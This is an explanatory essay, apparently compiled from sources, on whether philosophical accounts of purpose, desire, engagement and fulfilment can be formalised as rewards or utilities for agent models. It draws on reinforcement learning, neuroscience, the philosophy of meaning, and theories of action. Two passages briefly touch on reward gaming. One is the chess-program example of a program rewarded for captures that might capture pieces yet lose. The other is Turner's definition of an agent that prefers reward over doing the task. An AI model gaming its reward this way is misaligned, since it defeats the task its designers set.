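# Can philosophical accounts of purpose be made precise enough to model an agent's goals?

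## What is a purpose, and what would it take to model one?

A purpose is what an act, or a longer undertaking, is for. Philosophers of action study what it is to do something for a reason, and many hold that passing wants, settled plans and projects that run for years are different sorts of purpose. Researchers who build formal models of agents, whether human, animal or artificial, mostly use one quantity, a reward or a utility, and treat the agent as trying to maximize it. Whether one quantity is enough depends partly on mathematics and partly on what purposes are.

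At ten on a Saturday morning, a woman wants a cup of coffee. She has also been learning the cello for two years and has a lesson every Tuesday, but right now the cello is in its case and she is not thinking about it.

Her wanting coffee is a want, a state at a given time that favours some outcome or activity and tends to move her towards it. It will be gone by half past ten, and a cup from a neighbour would end it as well as one she brewed herself. The cello is a project, a long-running undertaking that organises many acts and gives her reasons for them. Unlike the coffee, it is not something a neighbour could give her. She also has an intention, a settled plan to act that resists reconsideration and guides further planning. She intends to play at a friend's birthday in June, though she has done nothing about it yet.

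"Goal" is the neutral word for whatever an agent is modelled as aiming at, so it can cover the coffee, the birthday and the cello. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the word slightly more narrowly. On their view, a goal steers behaviour rationally, whereas a desire may never affect behaviour, and a goal combines with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who aims to finish the Boston marathon and to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching prevents injury.

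### Is the cello just a longer want?

Duration alone cannot distinguish a purpose from a want, because wants can last too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he buys them. For most of that time the want is "standing", meaning that he has it but it isn't affecting what he thinks, feels or does. Only now and then does it become "occurrent", or active. It is still a want throughout, and it ends when he buys the skates.

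Betzler (2025), in *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, looks for the difference in the reasons a project supplies. In Betzler's example, Anna's project of saving the rainforest gives her reason to do many different types of thing, repeatedly: negotiate with the Brazilian government, rally support, sell rainforest herbs to raise awareness. These actions are connected by a set of values and norms about what saving a rainforest involves. Anna also has reason to feel certain things, such as anger at companies that threaten the forest and solidarity with others who care about it. The cellist likewise has reason to practise scales, change her strings, and listen to a recording on the train. She also has reason to be embarrassed by a sour note, whereas wanting coffee doesn't give anyone a reason to feel proud.

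According to Betzler, the reasons that come from a project have four features. They hold for the person whose project it is, not for everyone. They extend over time. They persist if the project goes somewhat worse or her enthusiasm fades, and they are reasons to disregard considerations that would undermine it. Finally, they are reasons to value the pursuit for its own sake, not only for its completion. Betzler concludes that projects do not reduce to wants, plans or goals. Scheffler (2004) presents a similar idea in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, arguing that valuing a project for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of reasons.

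A philosopher who prefers to work with wants alone can point out that wants need not aim at an end product. The woman may want to play the cello for its own sake. Her wish to play a minuet tonight is then called a realizer desire, because playing the minuet is an instance of what she wants, whereas a trip to buy rosin is only a means to it. The philosopher can also cite a precedent in the dispute over whether intentions are anything more than desires and beliefs. Donald Davidson explained acting for a reason by a favourable attitude plus a belief, but came to see that this fits badly with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pure intending, as when someone intends to write a book review and has not yet opened the book. Michael Bratman treats intentions as states in their own right. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the older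 view that an intention consists only of a desire and a belief.

If that works for intentions, it is worth trying for projects. The hard part would be Betzler's third mark. A want, however strong, only adds weight in favor of an option, whereas the cello is supposed to give her reason not to weigh some considerations at all. But a strong enough want could lead her to spend Saturday the same way, so watching her for a day won't show whether she has a project or just a strong want.

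### Theories of desire

The most widely held theory of desire, the philosophers' usual word for wanting, defines it in terms of action. In the more careful version that Michael Smith has defended, to want coffee is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get it. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter, since she is disposed to do so. Even this version has awkward cases. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will lead to a double fault, and whose nerves about this make him disposed to serve that way. Nobody would conclude that he wants to double fault. People also seem able to want things that no act of theirs could bring about, such as never having been born.

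Rival theories of desire start from something else that normally accompanies wanting. Some philosophers say that wanting coffee is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has it. Critics reply that pleasure looks more like an effect of getting what one wants. Other philosophers say that wanting coffee is believing that it is good, or having it appear good. It is then puzzling that rats want to get away from cats, since rats presumably have no notion of the good. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations in favour of the thing. Timothy Schroeder draws on the neuroscience of dopamine and identifies desires with whatever drives a certain form of unconscious learning from reward. Oddly, this implies that a creature could have desires while being unable to move or feel. According to holistic theories, a desire is a state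 that has enough of these features.

Modellers have tended, often without saying so, to adopt the action-based theory. It gives them something to measure, because the stronger of two wants is the one an agent would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both. One drawback is that the theory treats only dispositions to act as essential, which makes the cellist's embarrassment at the sour note a side effect. On Betzler's account, that embarrassment is part of having the project.

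### Reward and utility

In the usual formal model, an agent interacts with its surroundings one step at a time. Sutton and Barto (2018) define the parts of this model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward). A state is the situation the agent bases its choice on, and an act is what it chooses. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, or the probability of each act. After each act the agent receives a number, the reward, which is assigned by a rule called the reward function. The reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the present state and act, not on earlier history. A modeller can still account for the past by including anything that still matters in the description of the state.

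The agent's aim is the largest expected total, where "expected" means the average over what chance may bring. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose that each evening the woman either drinks coffee with a magazine, for a reward of 1, or practises the cello. The first ten evenings of practice bring a reward of 0, and each one after that brings 3. Let the state be the number of evenings she has practised, which keeps the rewards Markov. The discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ) for the policy "always coffee" and 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) for "always cello". If γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 for coffee and about 10.5 for the cello, so she practises. If γ is 0.8, they are 5 and about 1.6, so she chooses coffee every evening.

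Every figure would stay the same if, instead of the cello, she spent ten evenings on unpleasant overtime to buy an espresso machine, and each evening's coffee after that were worth 3. The model distinguishes her evenings only by how much reward comes and when, so if the cello differs in kind from coffee, the model leaves that difference out.

Placing the computation of reward outside the agent is also odd when the agent is a person. Sutton and Barto put it there because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This makes sense for a machine with a designer. Their chess program gets +1 for winning and nothing for capturing pieces, because if it were rewarded for captures, it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. The woman, however, chose her own goal when she took up the cello, and she could give it up.

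A utility function ranks outcomes or whole histories by assigning them numbers. An agent receives reward step by step and the rewards are summed, whereas utility can be assigned to a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the orthodox rule that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility in this sense represents preferences, not an amount of pleasure, as economists once thought. The encyclopedia traces this change to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, who began with preferences and constructed numbers to match. Utility measures how strongly an agent pursues something compared with other things, and is not a further thing it pursues. In an example from the Alignment Forum's entry *utility function*, the agent pursues chocolate ice cream, not the utility assigned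 to it.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be understood well as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Much of the claim depends on what "well" means.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) state the hypothesis precisely. They define a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and acts) and over gambles on those histories. A reward function, together with a discount, expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. Under this definition, the hypothesis is true of goals that meet certain conditions and false of others. They also distinguish goals the agent itself holds, as the cellist does, from goals a designer holds on the agent's behalf, as with the chess program.

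One of the conditions is that the agent can compare any two outcomes, even if it is indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think the field passes over this condition too quickly. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask what common scale we could use to compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. The cellist may likewise have no view on how many good breakfasts would make up for a ruined recital, which is different from finding the two equally good. Abel and colleagues do not want to discard reward, but they want researchers to notice what they give up when they express a goal as a reward.

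In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose something bolder, that maximising reward is enough to drive most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. This claim is about abilities, so someone could accept it and still doubt that reward captures what a project is.

### Four tests of precision

Disputes about whether an account of purpose is precise often stay unresolved because "precise" can mean several things. Four questions help separate these meanings. Can anyone state the account exactly? Does it predict different behaviour from its rivals? Can an engineer build it into an agent? Can evidence count for or against it?

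An account can do well on one question and badly on another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if a goal is just a fixed way of behaving, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. Any policy in which the present state determines the act will maximise reward if the agent gets +1 whenever it follows the policy and −1 whenever it does not. This account is exact and easy to build. But it fits a woman who practises the cello daily, one who never takes it out of its case again, and one who taps the case three times whenever she walks past, so it predicts nothing about any of them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prefer to treat goals as preferences, which also rank different ways of behaving.

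Betzler's account has the opposite strength and weakness. It implies that a novelist who has finished a book still has reason to be proud of it and to worry about its readers, whereas a mere desire for a finished book would end once the book was finished. The account describes the reasons people have, so it predicts behaviour only in people who respond to those reasons. It also relies on norms that settle "more or less determinately" what a project is about, which no programmer could implement as it stands.

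An exact definition of a goal may also be impossible to implement. Bowling and colleagues note that, for an agent whose preferences fit a utility function, one can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far. In general, this definition requires a complete memory of the past, and a limited agent may be unable to compute the reward.

Abel and Ho describe a test psychologists use to tell goals from habits. A rat learns to find water at one place in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. The rat's behaviour was goal-directed if it soon stops going to the old place, and habitual if it keeps going there. An experimenter could similarly cancel the cellist's birthday party and see whether she goes on practising. If she stops, the party was the goal. If she carries on, that would fit either a project or a habit, and the experimenter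 would need a second manipulation to tell which.

### Three claims to keep separate

Arguments about purpose and reward often conflate three claims: that projects can be formalised, that a reward function is enough to formalise them, and that an agent with projects is in fact a reward maximiser.

One could formalise projects without using reward. A reward function is one goal language, or formal system for writing goals. Abel and Ho list ten others, including temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events, and small programs that generate rewards. They rate eight of the eleven as more expressive than Markov reward.

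A reward function could fit everything the cellist does without describing anything inside her. The same is true of a utility function. As the ice cream example under *utility function* shows, two different sets of numbers can match the same choices, and the agent may represent neither of them.

An agent that has learned from reward need not aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, then on Turner's account each press strengthens the computations that led to the binning, which are about rubbish and bins and not about the button. To the objection that training selects for agents that collect reward, Turner replies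 that it selects just as hard for whatever goes along with reward during training, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Turner argues from how learning works and not from an experiment, restricts the argument to certain learning methods, and allows that some people do care about reward for its own sake, but the argument is enough to show that being trained by reward is different from aiming at it.

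Turner's definition also suggests asking the woman whether she would take the pleasure something gives her without the thing itself. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The woman might well say the same about her coffee, but it is much less clear that she would give up playing the cello for the good feeling of having played it.

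## How do wanting, engagement and fulfilment differ?

If the woman would not trade playing the cello for the good feeling of having played it, she values something in it besides pleasure. Part of what she values may be engagement, which is active, attentive involvement in an activity over time, whether or not the activity reaches an end. Another part may be fulfilment, which here means that her project goes well, or that she realises it, through her own activity. Fulfilment in this sense is not a feeling, and it differs from getting what one wants because a want can be satisfied by luck.

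Wanting, engagement and fulfilment usually go together, and it takes slightly unusual cases to separate them. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) borrows one from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man longs for a country walk after a morning's work, but he gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and he reluctantly goes to help. Suppose that an hour later he is completely absorbed in the conversation. He is then engaged in something he did not want to start.

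Getting what one wants can also leave one empty. At twenty, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised he would not. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya 2014) treats Mill's breakdown as a model for people whose projects succeed but who still feel that something is missing. And a project can be realised when nobody is left to want it or engage in it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge around 1830 and died in 1859, when little more than the towers was standing. Other engineers finished it to a modified design in 1864.

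### "Wanting" without "liking"

Psychologists have produced craving without enjoyment in the laboratory. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review three decades of this work in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, for a brain process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and hard to ignore, and "liking" for the pleasure of receiving the reward. In their theory, dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking", and repeated drug use leaves the dopamine system of susceptible people over-reactive to drug cues for months or years. An addict may then "want" a drug more and more while "liking" it the same or less.

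Experimenters measure "liking" in a rat by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But when the researchers ran a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give chocolate normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting it. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, yet they kept pressing the one for cocaine.

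Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, went further and made rats seek out pain. They put a light-sensitive protein into neurons of the central amygdala, a region that receives dopamine, so that a laser could activate those neurons. Each rat then went into a chamber with a metal rod that shocked it on contact, and the laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, which lacked the protein, touched the rod about three times on the first day, kicked bedding at it as rodents do at a threat, and by the third day mostly kept to the far end of the chamber. Rats with the protein in neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor took about 14 shocks a day, and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and contacts fell to less than 15% of their earlier level. When the laser came back on the fifth day, the rats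 were attracted to the rod again.

Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks simply because the laser was pleasant. They let the rats switch on the laser themselves, with no rod and no shock. Some did, a few of them at very high rates. Others did not, yet they had gone back to the rod nearly as often as those that did. This is good evidence against the simple explanation, although there were only eleven such rats, including those from a second group with the protein in all types of central amygdala neuron. The shocks presumably still hurt, because in an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, stimulated rats showed no significant difference from controls in how often they flinched or jumped when they first touched the rod.

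The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls regards the separation between wanting and liking as only apparent. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that a single specification of a goal accounts for both an animal's work to get it and the emotion when it arrives. Rolls points out that this is economical, because genes that specify a reward have to produce both. A shared specification would explain why wanting and liking so often occur together. It is harder to reconcile with a rat that climbs over a barrier to be shocked, though producing that behaviour required a laser in the rat's brain.

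These experiments separate wanting from pleasure, but fulfilment is different from both. A rat's lip-licking shows that it likes the taste of sugar, but rats do nothing comparable to taking cello lessons for two years. The evidence about fulfilment comes mostly from arguments about human cases.

### Activities with and without an end point

Aristotle distinguished two kinds of doing. *The 'Energeia-Kinesis' Distinction and Aristotle's Theory of Action* (1981) gives learning something and building a house as examples of *kinesis*, a process directed at a goal, and seeing and contemplating as examples of *energeia*, an activity not directed mainly at anything beyond itself. Aristotle's test uses verb tenses. At any moment when I am seeing, I have also seen, so nothing further has to happen for the seeing to be complete, whereas while I am building a house, I have not yet built it.

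The test gives awkward results for cases like walking. Gonzalez, in *The Ancient Reception of the Distinction Between 'Activity' (Energeia) and 'Motion' (Kinêsis)*, traces an intense ancient debate about the passage back to a critique by Plotinus. Plotinus held that a walker is fully walking from the start, and only the distance remains unfinished. If he is right, the same steps can be complete under one description and incomplete under another.

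Setiya's modern version uses this and borrows the linguists' terms "telic", for activities that aim at a final state in which they are finished, and "atelic", for activities that do not. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic, since one can stop but there is nothing to finish. According to Setiya, success in a life built around telic activities removes from it whatever mattered most. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. He suggests valuing the atelic activity within the telic one. When he writes a book, for example, he is also thinking about philosophy, and he can value that without waiting for the book to come out.

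Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, doubts that atelic activity can make a life meaningful. A life of strolling, smoking weed and hanging out with friends would be as repetitive as a life of one project after another. Setiya doesn't recommend such a life, but Kauppinen thinks Setiya's actual advice is also unstable. To philosophise in earnest about a problem, one has to care whether one solves it, so one can't coherently value the philosophising while treating the solution as pointless. Kauppinen also imagines an accountant who does complex mathematics in order to defraud pensioners. If she begins to doubt the meaning of her life, concentrating on the mathematics won't help her.

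Kauppinen proposes a third category, "weakly atelic" activity. Being a parent is never finished, but what a parent does on a given afternoon is still for the sake of something beyond that afternoon, a relationship that exists only as long as people keep it up. This seems to me the best description of the woman's cello playing. She will never be done with it, but an hour of scales would have little point if she had no interest in playing better.

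### Games

*The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* approvingly quotes Setiya, who suggests that people can take up a shared project in order to spend time with their friends, and not the other way round. People do something similar when they play games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen starts from Bernard Suits's idea that to play a game is to take on unnecessary obstacles voluntarily. Some people play because they want to win, which Nguyen calls achievement play. In striving play, a person adopts the goal of winning in order to have the struggle, which reverses the usual practice of choosing means for the sake of an end. The end is also disposable, since a card player may try hard to win every trick during the game and stop caring about tricks once it is over.

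Nguyen argues that such a player actually wants to win and is not just pretending. He points to what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which the fun lies in failing, but only if the player was trying to succeed. So she must want to stay upright for as long as the game lasts, even though she is playing in order to laugh at falling over.

A striving player and an achievement player may make the same moves during a game, so an observer who inferred their goals from the moves alone would conclude that both simply wanted to win. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see what they do between games. An achievement player has a reason to accept a much weaker opponent or a strategy guide that guarantees victory, while a striving player has a reason to refuse either one.

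### Wolf on attraction, worth and activity

A striving player needs a game to be absorbing, but it need not matter in any other way. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that a meaningful life requires more than absorption. A person must love something worthy of love and be able to engage with it actively. One of Wolf's examples is practising the cello. The cellist gives up ease and free time to practise, perhaps more than is good for her, though no duty requires it. On Wolf's account, she is motivated by the beauty of the music.

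Wolf defends the conditions by considering lives that lack one of them. An assembly-line worker or a conscripted soldier may know that the work is valuable and still feel no attachment to it. For the condition of worth, she uses Richard Taylor's variation on the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. In Taylor's version, the gods take pity and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks this makes Sisyphus's life good. Wolf disagrees, because she can imagine only two ways the substance could work. Either Sisyphus now sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or he has become too dull to notice that it is futile. The conditions also have to be connected. If the rolling happened to scare vultures away from a nearby town, and Sisyphus neither knew nor cared, his life would be no more meaningful than before.

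Wolf uses "fulfilment" for the feeling of doing what one loves. Robert Adams, commenting in the same volume, asks how much either that feeling or success matters. He finds the life of Claus von Stauffenberg deeply meaningful, although the plot Stauffenberg led to kill Hitler in 1944 failed. If Adams is right, engagement in something of great worth can make a person's life meaningful without fulfilment in the sense of the project's success.

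Nomy Arpaly, another commentator, would drop the condition of worth. Wolf had imagined a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. Arpaly answers that no normal adult could be satisfied by this. Anyone who claimed to be would probably be wrong about what goldfish understand, or would be going without company, learning and the pride of doing something difficult. But for a child with a severe intellectual disability, keeping a goldfish alive might be an achievement at the edge of his abilities, and it might really fulfil him. Facts about human needs explain both verdicts, so Arpaly thinks the explanation does not require objective value. This seems right about people as they are, but it does not settle the case of Sisyphus, because the gods have changed his needs.

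Arpaly also observes that people who love art act for the sake of art, and that someone who helped his wife because loving her makes his life meaningful would have "one thought too many". A model of the cellist should therefore represent the music as her goal, not the meaning that her life may gain as a result.

### Is it good for you to achieve your projects?

Meaning differs from welfare, since a meaningful life could go badly for the person who lives it. Philosophers of welfare disagree about whether achieving a project is good for a person in itself or only because it satisfies a desire.

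Dorsey (2011), in *First steps in an axiology of goals*, begins with John Buchan, who wrote *The Thirty-Nine Steps*, served in Parliament and became Governor-General of Canada. Dorsey thinks Buchan's life went extremely well, mainly because his long-term projects succeeded. Dorsey defines a "global project" as one that gives a person's life a narrative unity, depends on what the person does and decides, and covers the whole life or a long segment of it. Being a kidnap victim may unify a life story, but it doesn't depend on the victim's actions and decisions in the required way. Pouring another cup of coffee is too brief, and going to church every Christmas lasts for decades but organises too little of the person's life. Some global projects have a goal, such as climbing K2, while others consist in continuing to be something, such as a philosopher. Dorsey calls it a "fool's errand" to look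 for a precise line between projects and smaller satisfactions, and leaves borderline cases to considered judgement.

The example of Buchan does not show that projects matter in themselves because, as Dorsey grants, Buchan surely satisfied many desires too. A desire theorist can say that these satisfied desires, rather than the projects, made his life good. The usual objection to desire theories is that they count too many satisfied desires as benefits. In Derek Parfit's example, someone injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies you with it for life. Every morning you have an intense desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once, with no pleasure and no pain. You satisfy thousands more desires than you would have otherwise, but it is hard to believe that you are any better off.

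Heathwood answers that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, which the action-based theory uses, Gosling's man must have wanted to visit his acquaintance, because he went. In the other sense, people want only what they find appealing, and only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood argues that only the satisfaction of desires in this second sense, which he calls genuine attraction, makes a life go better. Parfit's addict is disposed to take the drug but need not be attracted to it. The work on dopamine complicates this answer a little. "Wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense is more than a disposition to act, since it makes its object magnetic, yet it can occur with no expectation of pleasure. Heathwood says that people tend to view what attracts them "with pleasure or gusto", and he would need to rely on this claim to exclude the addict whose craving feels like attraction.

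Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, restricts what counts towards a person's welfare in a different way. On his values-based theory, it is good for a person to realise, knowingly and through her own activity, something she values. To value something, rather than merely desire it, she must care about it stably and for its own sake, identify with caring about it, and treat it as justifying what she does. The theory excludes urges to knock down icicles. It also excludes the wish that a sick stranger one met on a train should recover, if one does nothing about it. Raibley concedes that the emphasis on identification may neglect needs and drives that people never reflect on, so he adds that a person's values should also fit her fixed drives and emotional responses.

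The theories have different implications for particular people. Heathwood thinks it is good for a devoted fan when the team wins, but on the values-based theory the win does not count, because the fan did nothing to bring it about. Dorsey allows that a man could drift into a successful career as an accountant, without ever deciding to or being fully aware of it, and still have a global project. That is harder to accept if, as Raibley requires, people must realise their values knowingly. Brunel had died by the time his bridge opened in 1864, so the opening satisfied no desire he still had, and he did not know of it. If it was still a success of his, that is because of how it related to what he had done thirty years earlier.

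### A first formal sketch

These differences suggest that wanting, engagement and fulfilment are not three amounts of one thing, because they apply to different spans of time. One way to write this down is:

- W(x, t) is how strongly the agent wants x at time t.
- E(a, s, t) is how engaged the agent is in activity a from time s to time t.
- F(h, P) is how far a whole history h fulfils a project P.

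The first line has the most scientific support. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) model "wanting" as a learned value that the animal's current bodily state adjusts immediately. In simplified form, W = κV, where W is how much the animal "wants" the reward, V is the value it has learned for a cue, and κ depends on its bodily state. For instance, κ is above 1 when the animal is hungry and below 1 when it is full. If κ is 1, the animal "wants" the reward as much as past experience would predict.

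Since κ is always positive, multiplying by it can never turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one, but this change does happen in rats. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that had learned that a certain lever announced a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They shrank from the lever whenever it appeared. Experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' bodies of sodium, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. For such cases Zhang and colleagues add log κ instead of multiplying by κ, so that W = V + log κ. If V is −1.3, as in one of their simulations, then any κ above about 3.7 makes the lever attractive. What the rat had learned stayed the same, and only its valuation at that moment changed. The model covers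 wants that a cue sets off, but not the woman's considered wish to play at her friend's birthday in June, which Berridge would class as a cognitive want.

Engagement needs an interval because nobody can be absorbed for an instant. Intervals also make it possible to distinguish telic from atelic activities. An activity is atelic if it also occurs in every part of its interval, at least down to some minimum such as a single step of a stroll, and telic if it does not. Strolling is atelic because someone who strolls from two o'clock until three also strolls from two until half past. Building a house is telic, since a builder who takes a year to do it does not build the house in any one month of that year. The sketch does not include a way to measure attention or a limit on how much distraction engagement allows.

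Fulfilment depends on the whole history. If a pill gave the woman overnight the skill that ten years of practice would have given her, her fingers, her memory of the notes and her next recital might be the same as if she had practised, but she would not have learned the cello. The significance of a single event can also depend on what surrounds it. Dorsey compares an academic and a politician who give the same talk at the same university. The talk is a natural step in the academic's career but a curiosity in the politician's. We also have to choose how far h should extend. If Brunel's project was fulfilled in 1864, h has to continue after his death in 1859, but if an agent has to know about the fulfilment, h should end when he dies.

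P is undefined too. If Dorsey is right that no sharp boundary separates projects from other goals, then nobody can specify this input to F exactly. There is also nothing yet to connect the three lines, such as a rule for how a project the woman already has should affect what she wants this evening.

The largest gap is Wolf's condition of worth, because a modeller who assigns a number to each project's worth needs some basis for it. If the basis is the agent's own wants, rolling the stone scores very highly for Sisyphus after his injection, which is the result Wolf set out to avoid. If the basis is other people's wants, the goldfish becomes a worthy project as soon as the neighbours grow fond of it, and Wolf finds it puzzling that their interest should make such a difference. She answers "No one in particular" to the question of who decides which projects are worthwhile. She does suggest some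 signs of worth that a modeller could try to measure, such as usefulness, difficulty and the chance to develop one's powers, but she offers them as conjectures and says plainly that she has no theory of objective value.

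## How does a single act belong to a larger project?

People carry out long projects through short acts. Over two years, the woman has drawn her bow across the strings many thousands of times, but no single stroke looks like learning the cello. A model that connects her project with what she does this evening must represent how a single stroke relates to those two years of learning.

Much of the modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and its example of a man at a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is working the pump. He is working it to fill a house's water supply with water he knows is poisoned, and he is doing that to poison the people inside. Each description gives the intention behind what the previous one described. Anscombe treats them as descriptions of a single action, which can be intentional under one description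 and not under another. If the man did not know about the poison, he would still be poisoning the household, but not intentionally. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads Anscombe as denying that a man who did know could escape a charge of murder by deciding that he had only intended to earn his pay.

If we ask the woman the same questions as she draws her bow, she can answer that she is playing a scale because she is practising, practising because she is learning the cello, and learning the cello in order to become a musician. On Millgram's reading, an action extends only as far as the agent understands how each thing brings about the next. The man hopes that killing the members of the government in the house will lead to a utopia, but he has no real idea how, so his action ends with the change of regime. The woman knows how scales teach her left hand where the notes are,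 but if she has only a hazy notion of how lessons turn someone into a musician, then becoming a musician is something she hopes for, not part of her action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Anscombe also thinks that the whole action must have a point, such as pleasure or health, which is not a further action in the series.

### Means, parts and "counting as"

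In the pump example, a single arm movement fits every description. Learning the cello, by contrast, takes many bow strokes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that answers to the "Why?" questions can also refer to the future. Millgram points out that the answers may be related to one another in several ways, and warns against basing a theory of action on only one of these relations.

Rosining the bow is a means to playing. It comes first, and her teacher could just as well do it for her. The first note of the scale is a part of playing the scale, so she has to play it herself. An act can also count as another act, given the circumstances. Anscombe later described someone who, by putting ink on paper, signs their name, joins a petition and keeps a promise, without anything further having to happen. Likewise, if the woman's teacher has asked for G major every day, playing it this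 evening counts as doing what he asked.

These relations fail in different ways. She may rosin the bow perfectly and still play badly, so the means succeeds but the end does not. If the telephone interrupts her after four notes, she has played part of a scale but not a scale. And if her teacher asked for D major but she misheard and played G, she has played a complete scale without doing what he asked, although the same movements would have fulfilled his request if he had asked for G.

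An hour's practice is related to her project in all three ways. It is a means to playing better, and the overnight pill could replace it only in that role. It is also a part of learning the cello, and it counts as carrying out the project, whereas playing the same notes for an hour to demonstrate a cello to a customer would not.

### Larger actions that explain smaller ones

Someone who is breaking eggs may explain that she is making an omelette. On Davidson's account, her explanation is shorthand for one that cites a want and a belief. Michael Thompson thinks the reverse, that explanations citing wants and beliefs depend on explanations like hers, which he calls naive. In a naive explanation, a larger action in progress explains a smaller one that is part of it. Bianchin's *Intentions and Intentionality* describes this as locating the act within an event that is still unfolding.

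If "I want to" does not name a state of mind that causes the act, Thompson has to explain what the phrase is for. He imagines a community whose members explain acts only by other acts. A cellist buying strings for a party in June would say that she is buying them because she is playing at a party, but if asked whether she was playing at a party, she would have to say no. To avoid this confusion, people start to say "I am going to play", "I intend to play" or "I want to play", depending on how far along the action is. On this account, a want is more like the earliest stage of an action than like a belief.

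Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, sets out an objection from failed attempts. A man says that he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly in the house. He is not making the sandwich, so that cannot be his reason, yet he clearly has one. Presumably his reason is that he wants the sandwich, and it is hard to believe that he would have had a different kind of reason if there had been jelly. Thompson replies that the same argument would show that nobody ever has a reason to get a knife, only to try to get one, since the knives might all be dirty. Speaks observes that this reply suggests the argument is wrong but does not show where. The objection does depend on there never having been any jelly, since a man who runs out halfway was making a sandwich, just as someone who gives up the cello after two years was learning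 it.

### Doing what one never finishes

"I made a salad" implies that there was once a salad, but "I was making a salad" does not. In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby describes Ann, who sets out to run a mile but twists her ankle and stops. Ann was running a mile, although she never ran one. Thompson's explanations depend on this difference. In *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, Speaks (2009) points out that "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason, whereas "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" does not.

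A person can be engaged in a project while doing nothing towards it at that moment. In one of Thompson's examples, a man is still organising the peasants while he takes a nap. Similarly, the woman is learning the cello at ten on Saturday morning, even though it is in its case and she is thinking about coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes an explanation in terms of intention. On this explanation, someone who stops to cook a snack is still writing a letter because she represents herself as writing it, and this representation guides what she does. If that is right, Thompson's account still needs intentions to distinguish a nap in the middle of a project from the end of the project.

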